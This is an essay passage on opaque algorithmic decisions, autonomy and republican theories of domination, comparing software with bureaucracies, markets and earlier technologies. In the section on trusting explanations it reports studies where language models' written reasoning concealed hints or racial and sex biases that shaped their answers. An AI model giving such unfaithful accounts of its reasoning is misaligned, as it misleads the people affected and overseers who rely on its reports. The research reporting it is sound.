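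Lara (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy but denies that this always makes opacity wrong. The systems that distribute public goods and services most efficiently are often ones nobody can explain. Lara objects to critics who treat the lack of an explanation as an attack on people's dignity, and argues for a more flexible transparency requirement that sometimes lets organisations leave decisions unexplained.

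If an opaque program dispatched ambulances in a way that saved a hundred more lives a year than any readable program could, few patients would insist on the readable one. A lender would have a much weaker excuse for using an opaque model that slightly reduced its losses from unpaid loans. The argument from freedom is consistent with this difference, because it gives a reason against opacity that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

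### Are people any easier to explain?

In 2019 John Zerilli and three colleagues objected that critics hold software to a higher standard than they hold people. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through her brain. A hiring committee might tell a candidate that his references were unconvincing, and he would normally accept this as an explanation. The philosopher Alex London similarly noted that doctors rely on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands.

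Vaassen replies that he holds people and software to the same standard. Applicants need to know which changes would have altered the result, but they don't need to know about neurons or lines of code. A committee that hid its criteria would wrong them just as GOV-1 does. Even a committee that gives its reasons honestly may not meet this standard, because its members may mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without realising it, and the reasons they give would then leave out part of the cause. Vredenburgh also extends her argument to bureaucracies that use no software.

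This answers the charge of a double standard, but it also means opacity is not a fault unique to machines. Rubel and colleagues suggest that one reason to worry more about software is that people have learned to allow for the limits of human judgement, but may have no comparable sense of how programs go wrong.

With software, the lender can also run Marta's application again with only the missed payment removed and see whether the decision changes, whereas a loan officer who has seen the original application can't forget it and decide again. A company that uses software and refuses to run this test therefore has less excuse for its silence than a human committee does.

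### Gaming, and who benefits from secrecy

Organisations often say that they must keep their criteria secret because people would game them, and Vaassen takes this concern seriously. If people learned that GOV-1 favoured members of debating clubs, students would join just to get a job. The clubs might then teach debating less well, and the government would learn less about an applicant from membership. Publishing the criteria could also help those who can most easily meet them, such as families who can afford a private university. Vaassen also mentions the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's worry that experts who must justify every decision to the public may stop using good reasons that only other experts can appreciate.

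Cofone and Strandburg think decision-makers exaggerate the danger of gaming. The two scholars count behaviour as gaming only if it is bad for society and gets people results they don't deserve. Marta would be gaming the system if she moved her debts into her sister's name to get the loan, but not if she paid them off, because that would make her a safer borrower, which is what the lender wants. The lender can tell her that debts matter without helping her hide them. Cofone and Strandburg also cite research suggesting that transparency can sometimes make a system's predictions more accurate even though some people game it.

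In their main argument, Cofone and Strandburg treat opacity as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from her own and whom she cannot fully supervise. For example, a homeowner might rely on an estate agent who would rather sell quickly than wait for a better offer. Cofone and Strandburg argue that public bodies, and some private companies, make decisions as agents of the public. Secrecy lets them serve their own interests instead, so the public should not simply accept their word that secrecy is necessary.

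Cofone and Strandburg propose looking at a system's pattern of errors to find out when secrecy hides a problem. Suppose a lender's program refuses 300 of every 1,000 people who would have repaid, but approves only 20 of every 1,000 who would not. The lender may have protected itself by turning away good borrowers. A large difference in error rates between social groups would also be a warning. Either pattern would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the lender could rebut, perhaps by showing how much it loses on each unpaid loan. Publishing error rates does not teach anyone how to cheat, so the public could ask for these figures first. The lender might then have to give applicants, regulators and competitors different information, depending on what each could do with it.

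Some of these rates would be hard to calculate, because a lender, like an employer, never finds out how the people it rejected would have done. It is also debatable whether a private lender acts for the public, though Vredenburgh's account of unavoidable institutions gives one reason to treat it as if it did.

In their principal-agent argument, Cofone and Strandburg base the duty to disclose on the quality of decisions rather than on autonomy. Their proposal would expose many bad systems, but GOV-1 makes excellent decisions and still leaves the student unable to plan, so she would also need the argument from autonomy.

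### Can people trust the explanations they get?

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual causes of a result. Explanations that people can understand must leave out most of what happened inside a complex model, and Rudin warns that they may leave out those causes. Vaassen answers that every explanation omits details. He considers it an open question whether explanation methods are reliable, and one that researchers must investigate separately for each use.

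A lender can test a counterfactual explanation by entering the changed details and running the program again. The test shows what the program would do with a different form, but not what will happen when Marta tries to make the change. If she gets her debts down to 10 percent of her income by moving to a better-paid job, she loses the 10 points she had for time in her old job. She ends up with 570 points, and the lender refuses her even though its explanation was true.

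Language models raise a further problem because they can produce a convincing reason for any decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two models questions with hints about the answer, then examined the cases where a hint had changed the model's response. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures do not describe current systems.

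A hiring study from the same year is closer to Alice's situation. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several language models realistic details about a company and asked them to decide which applicants to interview. The models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of these preferences.

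An applicant who relied on such reasoning might be worse off than one who received no reason, because she would not know that she was still guessing. Much less is known about whether people who receive accurate explanations go on to get the job or the loan. Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing details that indicated race or sex and comparing the models' decisions. An employer could run the same test on its own software, but an applicant can't, because she sees only the result of her own application.

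## Is a person unfree under a system that has not yet interfered?

Suppose a courier named Samira has delivered meals through the same app for three years. She has a rating of 4.9, she works the hours she likes, and the company has never suspended her. But its terms allow it to close her account at any time without giving a reason. The company has not overridden any of her choices, so she has no complaint under an argument that objects only to overriding. Modern philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, still think she is unfree, because they hold that people are free only if nobody dominates them.

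### The kindly master

Roman republicans thought that a slave with a kind master was still unfree. The slave might always do as he pleased, but only because his master let him. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, applies the same reasoning to an employer who can legally fire workers at will. Even if the employer is indulgent and wishes he did not have this power, his workers depend on his goodwill lasting, so his will, not theirs, is ultimately in control.

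Pettit, the theory's best-known living defender, compares it with two others. For Thomas Hobbes, an obstacle made a person unfree only if it prevented her from doing what she wanted to do. Isaiah Berlin's objection was that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin compared freedom to having open doors, including doors one has no wish to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. The three theories give different answers about Samira:

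| What the company does | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks her from an area where she wants to work | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
| Blocks her from an area where she has no wish to work | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Blocks nothing, but could close her account at will | Free | Free | Unfree |

Pettit also defines interference broadly. Someone can interfere with a person's options by removing one, penalizing it, or misleading her about it, which includes manipulating how she sees it. Manipulation is hard to count as an override, but on this theory a company that could manipulate its users whenever it liked would dominate them.

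### Why good treatment is not enough

On Pettit's account, as Moen (2023) summarises it in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, a person is free if others cannot interfere with her simply as they please. Interference that she controls does not make her less free in this sense. If Marta asked her bank to hold every large payment for a day in case she changed her mind, the bank would be interfering with her payments, but on instructions she had given and could withdraw.

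*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses a 1996 definition by Pettit, which also requires that the powerful party be able to interfere with impunity. Samira's company can do this if other couriers are waiting for work, because it would then lose almost nothing by closing her account.

Kind people who have power over others are unlikely to interfere with them, but they still can, and that possibility changes how the others behave. One of Pettit's examples is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whom the legal scholar John Danaher discusses in an article for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. Nora's husband dotes on her and denies her almost nothing, but the law lets him stop her from doing many things, so she has to keep him happy. Samira may likewise avoid complaining about her pay on a couriers' forum, even though nobody has ever told her not to.

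Pettit's case against negative freedom relies heavily on the example of the slave. In *Freedom and Actual Interference*, Goldwater (2020) explains that slavery is such a clear example of unfreedom that philosophers can reject a theory for failing to account for it. One way to defend negative freedom is to count the risk of interference as well as interference itself. Lazar does this, though he counts only wrongful interference. Most slaves run a very high risk of wrongful interference, and even a kind master may die or sell them.

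The two views differ most when someone has unchecked power but is very unlikely to misuse it. Suppose Samira's company wrongly closes one account in 10,000 each year. A rival lets couriers appeal to an independent tribunal, but even after appeals it wrongly closes one in 1,000. Someone who cares only about risk would prefer Samira's company, while Pettit would have reason to prefer the rival. A courier supporting children could sensibly choose the lower risk. But she would be relying on the company to keep behaving well after a bad year or a change of owner, and she would have no tribunal to go to if it didn't. Lazar can also object to the company's power over her, but mainly on grounds of equality, which he thinks republicans wrongly treat as part of freedom.

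### Applying the theory to algorithms

Hoye and Monaghan, in an article that Danaher discusses, apply the republican theory to mass surveillance. Danaher extends their argument to any use of data-mining to nudge or constrain people, because such systems usually depend on surveillance for their data. Liberal critics had concentrated on the state's actions and on consent. Hoye and Monaghan thought this neglected companies such as Google and Facebook, whose users have usually given some form of consent. On the republican theory, that consent does not remove the companies' power over them. People who know that a system is monitoring them, and who cannot see its rules, will try to avoid trouble with it, as Nora does with her husband.

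Republicans have traditionally wanted to divide power among institutions that watch one another. Hoye and Monaghan argue that dividing power makes surveillance worse, because watching people takes few resources and every additional institution can do it. Danaher tends to agree, but notes that some activists expect the opposite, hoping that citizens will use the same tools to watch those who govern them.

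Hamilton gives everyday examples of domination. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browsing window so that ring advertisements don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. A teenager changes how she behaves towards her friends to improve her place in Snapchat's friendship rankings. Nobody has blocked either of them, but both have adapted to an algorithm they do not control. Hamilton also argues that companies can influence what people think and feel. He cites an experiment in which researchers made Facebook users' feeds more positive or more negative, and the users' own posts changed in the same direction. He accepts that recent research has eased some fears about feeds radicalising people, but thinks companies' power to influence people compromises freedom whether or not they use it.

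A change in behaviour does not prove domination, because people adapt to many things they cannot control, such as the weather and bus timetables. The feed is a better example than the man buying the ring, because he protected himself with a click or two, whereas a company can alter a feed at will and users may never notice. Users could close their accounts, but Hamilton replies that avoiding such systems altogether would mean giving up the email and shared documents that many jobs require. Even someone who avoided them would still live under politicians whom other people had elected after reading their feeds.

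*Freedom in the Digital Age* (Maas, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, extends the theory beyond online platforms to AI systems in healthcare and public administration. Maas argues that the organisations behind these systems dominate the people affected in three ways. The organisations make decisions that those people have to live with. Technical limits such as opacity make it hard to hold anyone accountable. The surrounding society also strengthens the organisations and makes it harder for others to challenge them.

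Imagine a patient whose hospital uses a program to order its waiting list. She had no say in what counts as urgent, she can't find out why she is 400th, and she can't afford to go anywhere else. Maas thinks making such a program explainable would not be enough, because the patient would understand the decision but still could not influence it.

Rubel, Castro and Pham treat freedom as having two conditions. A person must not be dominated, and she must be able to govern herself by her own values. Samira meets the second condition, because she knows what she wants from her work and acts on it, but she does not meet the first. Someone whom an app has manipulated into taking a loan may meet neither.

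### Can software dominate anyone?

For Pettit, only an agent can dominate, and an agent is a person or an organised group that can act on its will. A storm may ruin Samira's week, but it does not subject her to anyone's will. Software looks more like the storm than like Nora's husband. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton discusses, conclude that government by algorithm could even reduce domination. They argue that a program has no will, that it leaves officials less discretion, and that its decisions do not depend on whether someone is hungry, proud or in a bad mood. But they add that the people's representatives should be the ones to introduce the program and that citizens must be able to contest its results, because otherwise it may carry out its creators' will.

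The simplest answer to the objection is that the operator dominates. Pettit counts companies as agents, and Samira's company can alter its software or switch it off. The software is the company's means, as a guard dog is its owner's. This answer is less convincing when the operator cannot foresee or control what its system will do, which Lazar thinks is true of language models that have to interpret vague principles. The company can still withdraw such a model, so it controls whether people are subject to it, but not what happens to each of them. The answer is also less convincing for an applicant whom ten employers reject because they share a screening tool. Each employer controls only its own rejection. The tool's supplier could change all ten, but it may not know she exists.

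Hoye and Monaghan instead attribute the domination to the network as a whole. They call surveillance "functionally agentless" because its parts overlap so extensively and secretly that no individual agent makes much difference. This would cover the applicant, but it makes domination harder to distinguish from bad luck and leaves her with nobody to make demands of. Pettit is more cautious. He counts poverty, sexist norms and laws that favour employers as structural domination because they put people at the mercy of particular agents. He remarks that if impersonal forces were objectionable just because nobody controlled them, people would have to regulate changes in their language as the Académie française does. Danaher also doubts that the theory needs agentless power, since Pettit already allows for group agents, and some algorithmic systems may themselves meet certain conditions of agency.

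A third possibility is that nobody dominates the applicant and her complaint is about something else, such as exclusion. This view keeps the meaning of domination precise. But a defender of the argument from freedom could not then say she is unfree in the way a servant is, and would have to explain separately why her exclusion is wrong and who should end it.

That drawback seems acceptable in a few cases. Lazar considers a version of his virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, in which algorithms govern and the designers are dead. Nobody can change a rule on a whim, so the residents have no master, but they also cannot change a rule they hate. They lack a say in how they live, and calling this domination adds little.

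Few systems in use today are like that city. Managers at Marta's bank could change its fraud detector, and Uber did change its rules for drivers. In cases like these, the operator does dominate. Lazar points out that language and custom also shape what people can do, but it is hard to hold anyone responsible for them because nobody can revise them at will. People can blame a platform's owner and press for change, because the owner can revise the platform.

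### Is every dependence domination?

A passer-by could push Samira off her bicycle, and her dentist could hurt her badly. If the mere possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would be free, and the theory could not explain what is wrong with software in particular. Critics raise a version of this problem against Hamilton when they say that newspapers and television have a similar power to manipulate people. He agrees, and says that republicans could criticise those media as well.

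Pettit limits the theory. Domination comes in degrees, and it is greater when interference is easy and safe. The passer-by would risk prison, whereas the company risks very little. Pettit is also concerned mainly with basic liberties, such as speech, association, movement and changing one's job. Even for these, people need only enough protection to pass what he calls the *eyeball test*, in which they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear them, or defer to them, because of their power to interfere.

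The test gives sensible results for most of the digital examples. A listener has no reason to defer to Spotify, although it could remove her favourite song tomorrow. Uber drivers clearly do have a reason if they accept passengers they think are dangerous for fear of deactivation. Samira probably has one too if she lives on what she earns from the app. A student who delivers meals for pocket money may not, although the company could close her account just as easily. Whether a system dominates someone therefore depends partly on her other sources of income and on protections such as the right to form a union, so we can't tell by examining the software alone.

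Lazar thinks eliminating the possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable. Pettit's eyeball test partly answers him, because it requires only adequate protection. But it makes the theory less precise, since what counts as a good reason for fear depends on local standards.

### A published rule and a secret one

Two invented delivery companies, Northway and Southway, both close the account of any courier whose average rating falls below 4.60. Northway publishes this rule and, under an agreement with a couriers' union, can change it only with the union's consent. Southway keeps its rule secret and can change it at any time. Over a year they close the same number of accounts for the same reason, and Samira, a courier rated 4.9, would have kept her job at either. But Southway could close her account tomorrow because a manager disliked something she had posted online, while Northway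 would have to break its published rule to do the same.

Publishing the rule would not achieve this by itself. If Northway could rewrite it every night, Samira would know where she stood today but would still depend on the company's goodwill tomorrow. Unchecked power can also produce a fixed, public rule, such as a permanent ban on couriers over 50. Pettit therefore looks at who controls the people who make the rules. Even a good law will disappoint someone, and his *tough-luck test* is whether those who lose can reasonably put it down to bad luck rather than to a will hostile or indifferent to their interests. They can if they have an equal share of control over the lawmakers. Pettit designed the test for states, but the union's veto gives Northway's couriers something similar.

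Lazar calls the publicity of law an *accidental virtue*, a moral benefit that governments provide incidentally because they need people to know the law in order to obey it. He compares it with insurance. As long as nobody can predict who will be unlucky, insurance works only if the lucky subsidise the unlucky, which is a kind of fairness. Genetic testing could make the prediction possible, and a society that wanted to keep this fairness would then have to pay for it. Similarly, Southway's software can enforce a secret rule as well as a public one, so its couriers will learn the rule only if somebody makes the company tell them.

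### What would make this power acceptable?

Lazar does not conclude that companies and governments should give up algorithmic power, because he thinks people gain too much from platforms to abandon them. Somebody also has to set rules between users, or stronger users will exploit weaker ones. He even sees a chance to change unjust social patterns that have long been hard to shift. But good results are not enough to justify governing others. If one person decides what is best for everyone and nobody can hold him to account, the rest are still at risk of wrongful interference, and they are not his equals.

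Lazar therefore sets three conditions. The power must serve justified ends, such as stopping fraud. Whoever holds it must follow legitimate procedures. Under such procedures, people can learn the rules and influence them, officials apply the rules consistently and answer for misconduct, and people have some way to resist if all this fails. The holder must also have the authority to govern, which Lazar thinks can come only from the community concerned, through democratic procedures. He makes an exception for grave and urgent threats that only unaccountable power can meet, but expects these to be rare.

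Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, helps explain why Lazar treats authority as a separate condition. He thinks the board's decisions are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But it exists because Facebook decided to create it, so he thinks it has no authority to govern Facebook's users. He also criticises AI companies that present training a model to follow human values as a solution. At best, this training improves the ends the model serves, but the companies still decide questions of safety by themselves and out of public view.

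Robodebt had a justified aim, and an elected government ran it, but it failed the second condition because its letters did not tell people how officials had calculated their debts.

Authority is the hardest condition for a private company to meet. A platform with couriers in thirty countries has no single electorate, and it would be odd to ask a restaurant with six couriers to hold a vote on its dispatch software. Lazar allows that some decisions properly belong to one party, which may make them as it likes. His stricter standards apply to governing, which he defines as settling and enforcing the rules of an institution or community. The restaurant may not be governing in this sense, but a platform that sets the terms of work for a whole city probably is. For multinational companies, Hamilton proposes institutions above the state, such as the European Union. These would give people more control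 than national regulators can, though each person's share of that control would be very small.

Under the republican theory, the argument from freedom also applies to systems that have never overridden anyone. With Lazar's conditions added, it opposes building only those systems that fail to meet them. Southway could keep its software if it published its rule, gave its couriers a real say in any change, and let someone outside the company overturn its decisions.

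Some systems may be unable to meet the conditions. Lazar calls publicity "a forlorn hope in many cases" because machine learning is opaque. If people need to know the actual rules and nobody can state them, then even under the narrower conclusion, the company should not build the system for that purpose.

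## How do these systems differ from earlier machines and bureaucracies?

According to the argument from freedom, large opaque automated systems override people more than earlier technologies did. But writers were complaining about machines and offices that governed people secretly and on a vast scale long before a bank could freeze an account by computer. Some of their fears have little to do with software. They also took some protections for granted, such as an official who has to give a reason, and Marta had no such protection when she rang the helpline.

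### Offices as machines

In a 1909 speech in Vienna, translated as *Max Weber on Social “Bureaucratization”*, the German sociologist Max Weber compared bureaucracies with machines. He granted that bureaucracy was technically superior, just as machine tools were to manual work. But he feared that calculation was turning each worker inside it into a "small cog" whose only ambition was to become a bigger one. Weber thought nobody could stop this development, and he asked how people might keep some part of life out of it.

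Weber wrote more about the public in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of his posthumous *Economy and Society*. He described an office that follows fixed rules "without regard for persons" as fast and precise. Its officials hide what they know wherever they can, and the people it governs cannot do without it. Anyone who takes control at the top, even an occupying army, can use it because the officials keep working. Weber's bureaucracy therefore already had the scale, secrecy and lack of popular control that people now attribute to software.

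But Weber also thought that every official act had reasons behind it that people could debate, and that the governed could appeal from a lower office to a higher one. Even in the picture he mentioned of the judge as an automaton, someone puts in the documents and the fee, and the machine produces a verdict together with its reasons. His contemporaries angrily rejected this picture, perhaps, he thought, because a thoroughly bureaucratic court would come close to it.

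The political theorist Hannah Arendt had less faith in appeals. In *On Violence* (1970) she called bureaucracy rule by nobody, because so many offices share the responsibility that no one has to answer for the result. Citizens have nobody to argue with or put pressure on. She believed this deprived them of political freedom, the power to act, and she considered bureaucracy more tyrannical than rule by a tyrant, whom people can at least identify. The man on Marta's helpline, who could see only the word "restricted", fits her description well, although a bank with no computers could have employed someone like him.

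### From the assembly line to the learning machine

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul saw the danger in efficiency itself. *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954) is about "technique", meaning any rational method for getting the most efficient result. He included methods of propaganda, teaching and policing as well as machines. Ellul thought that once people have measured which of two methods is more efficient, they adopt it without really choosing. He also thought that techniques spread to every country and develop by their own logic, whatever people want from them. His theory covers scale and loss of control, but hidden reasons play little part in it because everyone can see why people adopted the efficient method. He also exaggerated the loss of control. Austrian voters, for example, refused in 1978 to let a completed nuclear power station open.

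The American historian Lewis Mumford, who feared for personal autonomy, argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since the late Stone Age. Craftsmen and farmers direct their own small-scale tools, while rulers direct huge centralised undertakings, which began when the first kings organised thousands of labourers to build for them. Mumford thought that authority in the centralised kind now lay in the system itself, "invisible but omnipresent", rather than in a king whom people could confront. He thought people accept this system because of a "magnificent bribe": it supplies plenty of food, transport, medicine and entertainment, provided that they want only what it offers.

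In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), was already worried about machines that learn. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* described checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. The designers of such machines lose an effective understanding of how the machines reach their conclusions. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. For example, if an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

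Wiener feared that people would lose the chance to intervene in time to make a difference. His criticism already included opacity and loss of control in roughly their present form, but the people who lose control in his examples are mostly the machine's owners and designers. He wrote much less about people like Marta, who are subject to a machine that someone else uses. An essay in The New Atlantis extends his warning to bureaucracies and any other organization whose steps and real aims people do not understand.

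By 1976 opacity had become a complaint about ordinary programs too. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was disturbed that people confided in ELIZA, a simple program he had written to imitate a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he argued that some decisions call for human judgement and should not be given to computers, even if computers could make them. He also described large programs, written entirely by people rather than learned from data, that had been patched by so many people over the years that nobody understood them. Organisations that depended on these programs could no longer state the criteria behind their own decisions and were afraid to change anything.

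Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, reviewed much of this tradition in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). His interest dated from December 1964, when a speaker at Berkeley urged students to stop "the machine", meaning the university, by putting their bodies on its gears and levers. Winner thought people had plenty of facts about technology but could no longer judge it sensibly. He also noticed that observers keep presenting technology as new, although medieval Europe was arguably already a sophisticated technological society.

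### Six kinds of system compared

Winner's remark is a good reason to test the claim of novelty one feature at a time. The tables below simplify each kind of system. Sager and Rosser (2021) explain in *Weberian Bureaucracy* that Weber's hierarchical, rule-bound and impersonal bureaucracy was an ideal type, or model. Real offices fit it only partly.

| | Reach and speed | Can the people affected learn the rule? | Where the rule comes from |
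|---|---|---|---|
| Factory line | One workforce, at the speed of the belt | Yes, they can watch the belt | Engineers and managers |
| Railway or road network | A whole country, but it takes years to build | Yes, from timetables and signs | Planners, companies and legislators |
| Paper bureaucracy | A whole country, at the speed of its clerks | Sometimes, because laws are public but offices keep secrets | Legislators and officials |
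| Market | The whole world, and prices can change within minutes | They can see the price but not everything behind it | Nobody in particular, since prices result from many separate deals |
| Rule-based software | Everyone on file, overnight | Only if the operator publishes it | Officials and programmers |
| Machine-learning system | Everyone on file, overnight or as they act | Often not, and the operator may not know it either | Past data, once somebody has chosen what to predict |

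| | Adjustment to the individual | Who can make an exception | How someone can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory line | None, because everyone keeps the same pace | A foreman who slows the belt | By quitting or going on strike |
| Railway or road network | None, because everyone uses the same route | A guard who holds the train for a minute | By travelling another way, if there is one |
| Paper bureaucracy | By category, plus whatever an official notices | The official or her superior | Seldom, if the office belongs to the state |
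| Market | Some, when buyers and sellers bargain | Any seller | By buying elsewhere or going without |
| Rule-based software | By category, using only the details on the form | Nobody, unless the operator lets staff step in | Easily with a shop, hardly at all with a benefits agency |
| Machine-learning system | Potentially continuous, as new data come in | Nobody, unless the operator lets staff step in | As with rule-based software, if the person knows about the system |

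### Reach and speed

Systems without software could already affect millions of people quickly. On 9 November 1965, a relay set too low at a power station in Ontario disconnected a line and overloaded the others. Within 15 minutes, about 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States had no electricity. Governments also acted quickly over long distances before computers. Weber observed that the modern state depended on the telegraph, the post and the railways. In Persia, he wrote, telegraph officials reported on the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities. But everyone also received the right to complain directly by telegraph, so the technology did not only strengthen the ruler.

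The relay did the same thing to everybody, whereas Robodebt's software calculated a separate debt for each person. It did this without the staff whose numbers had once limited how many people Centrelink could pursue.

Speed matters because a fast machine can do harm before its operator can react. Wiener compared the operator to a driver who cannot react before the car hits a wall. If clerks had cancelled the bank's several thousand suspicious payments by hand, some customers would have phoned before their payments were cancelled.

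### Rules that nobody wrote

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan object to comparing machine learning with a single human mind, a comparison used to excuse opaque software because brains are opaque too. Lenders, employers and universities rarely let one person decide as she likes. They use bureaucracies, with rules, records and appeals, partly because individuals are inconsistent and hard to understand. Machine learning in these institutions replaces part of a bureaucracy, so Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think people can still expect the protections a bureaucracy should provide.

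Software can apply rules that officials have already written. It can also imitate human judgement, as when a university trains a program on teachers' past grades and uses it to mark essays. The practice that the textbook calls *predictive optimisation* departs most from older ones. An institution chooses an outcome to predict, and a program searches past records for whatever predicts it.

Suppose a university's admissions committee is considering an applicant whose grades fell while she nursed her sick father. Its members can argue about how much credit, if any, she deserves for nursing him. If the university instead admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, they no longer have that argument. Nursing her father will help her only if similar applicants went on to get good grades. People can still debate what the system should predict, but the weight it gives to everything else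 depends on the data.

Having to choose an explicit target has advantages, because a committee's aims are often vague and its rules may not serve them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that American housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, for reasons that policymakers rarely stated. Officials who had to choose a target for a computer program would have had to say whom they were trying to help.

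Deriving rules from data is not new either. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons to predict who would break the terms of their release. He scored each man on 21 factors, giving one point for each favourable factor. One factor was the man's "social type", such as hobo or farm boy. Some of the factors were crude, but a prisoner could have added up his own score by hand and disputed it.

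The officials Max Weber described kept their rules from the public, but they knew what the rules were, so a court or a journalist could in principle get that information from them. The operator of a large, complex model may be unable to state any rule that explains its decisions.

### One system, adjusted to each person

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade compare algorithms with bureaucracies and markets. Their title refers to the political scientist James Scott's "high modernism", the attempt by states to reorganise societies so that officials could understand and control them. States imposed surnames so that they could tax people, and redesigned the streets of Paris to make the city easier to control. Machine learning continues this sorting of people into categories.

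The categories these systems sort people into can now change as people respond to them, much as prices change with what people buy. Netflix, for example, puts each viewer in one of more than 2,000 "microcommunities" and can move her when she watches something new. Unlike in a market, though, a company decides what the adjustments are for, such as keeping people scrolling so that they see more advertisements. Farrell and Fourcade think the hierarchy remains but is harder to see, and that people mistake its results for their own free choices.

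American lending illustrates why the difference matters politically. Lenders once refused loans in whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, a practice called redlining. Anyone who looked at a map could see the prejudice, and people in those neighbourhoods had a grievance in common. Credit scoring later gave each borrower an individual score, which made it harder for people to contest their treatment together. Some lenders' models now use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. Such a score may well be fairer to a reliable borrower from a redlined street, but if it is wrong, she may have to contest it alone.

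Lazar thinks the combination of reach and individual treatment sets algorithmic power apart. Laws and roads mostly shape behavior from the outside, while go-betweens such as brokers and matchmakers work inside a relationship and can adapt to the people in it. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago destroys a marriage this way, but he can manage only a few people at a time. A platform can act on billions of relationships and treat each one differently.

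A sceptic could answer that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, managed something similar with paper files. By 1989 it had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. Its officers planned campaigns to ruin the careers and friendships of particular dissidents. These methods were slower than anything a platform does, and they required about one person in every 60 or 70 to take part willingly.

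### The official who could make an exception

Much of what a public office does depends on the staff who meet the public. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers and welfare workers "street-level bureaucrats". He argued that they in effect make policy when they use their discretion, meaning their room to choose within the rules, to decide how to treat each person.

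In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had moved this discretion elsewhere. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, an official assesses each case herself and uses a computer, if at all, mainly to keep records. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, she enters the details on a screen and the program guides her towards a result, though she keeps some freedom to depart from it. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, no official handles the individual case, and the remaining staff design and manage the system or deal with questions and complaints. Dutch student grants had gone through this change, as had traffic fines once cameras could photograph speeding cars and computers could look up the number plates and issue the fines.

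Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to the people who turn the law into code. If a law promises a larger grant to students who live "away from home", somebody must decide whether this includes a student who spends three nights a week at her parents' house. A clerk would decide this for one student at a time, and another clerk might decide differently. A programmer decides it for every student before any of them has applied, perhaps without realizing that she is making law.

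The programmer also decides what an applicant can tell the office. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded carer. One question asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. Anyone who considered the question's purpose would have seen that the answer was absurd, but the form had no place to record the amputation. The scholars stress that such faults come from ordinary software, not machine learning.

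Mumford thought the loss of human officials was also politically harmful. Rulers had always depended on servants who had their own purposes and sometimes disobeyed, and automation removed this weakness. A program will send tax demands to a starving village that a human collector could have refused to ruin. But Weber gives reasons to doubt how often officials refuse. When Bismarck resigned after many years in power, he was surprised to find that the ministers he had trained to depend on him carried on as if nothing had happened.

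Discretion also harms people, because a clerk who can bend a rule for someone she pities can bend it against someone she dislikes. Weber observed that people demanded equality before the law to escape the favour and personal judgement of their old rulers. A claimant whose income depends on the clerk's good mood has to please her, as Nora has to please her husband. Software that applies a published rule to everyone frees him from this dependence, but it also removes the person who might have noticed that the rule made no sense in his case. This works well where the rule is clear and the cases are alike, as with speeding fines, but badly for people whose circumstances the rule does not anticipate.

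### Roads, clocks and electricity

The sceptic's best examples are technologies that hardly anyone now thinks of as a threat to freedom. On 18 November 1883 the railway companies of the United States and Canada replaced dozens of local times with a few standard zones. Nobody had asked the public, and Congress did not make the change law until 1918, but anyone who wanted to catch a train had to follow the new time. Roads have done far more harm. The US Department of Transportation estimates that building federal highways displaced more than a million people. A family that dislikes electricity can use candles, but it cannot keep the street dark or stop the local factory from starting a night shift.

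Lazar recalls that a century ago the philosopher John Dewey thought steam and electricity had changed how people live together more than anything before them. Lazar replies that earlier technologies changed society much more slowly than software does, over years or even centuries. This is true of most earlier technologies, though the railways switched clocks to standard time in a single day.

These examples show that earlier systems were also imposed on people who never agreed to them. They also weaken the complaint that nobody can leave an automated system. Marta could cancel a film subscription in a few minutes, but she couldn't stop dealing with the tax office or live by her own clock. Usually, only a machine's operator has been able to switch it off. When the automatic controls failed on John Glenn's spacecraft in 1962, he took over and flew it himself, which Mumford saw as a hopeful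 sign. Train passengers have never had controls to take over. Locks and barriers made disobedience impossible before software did.

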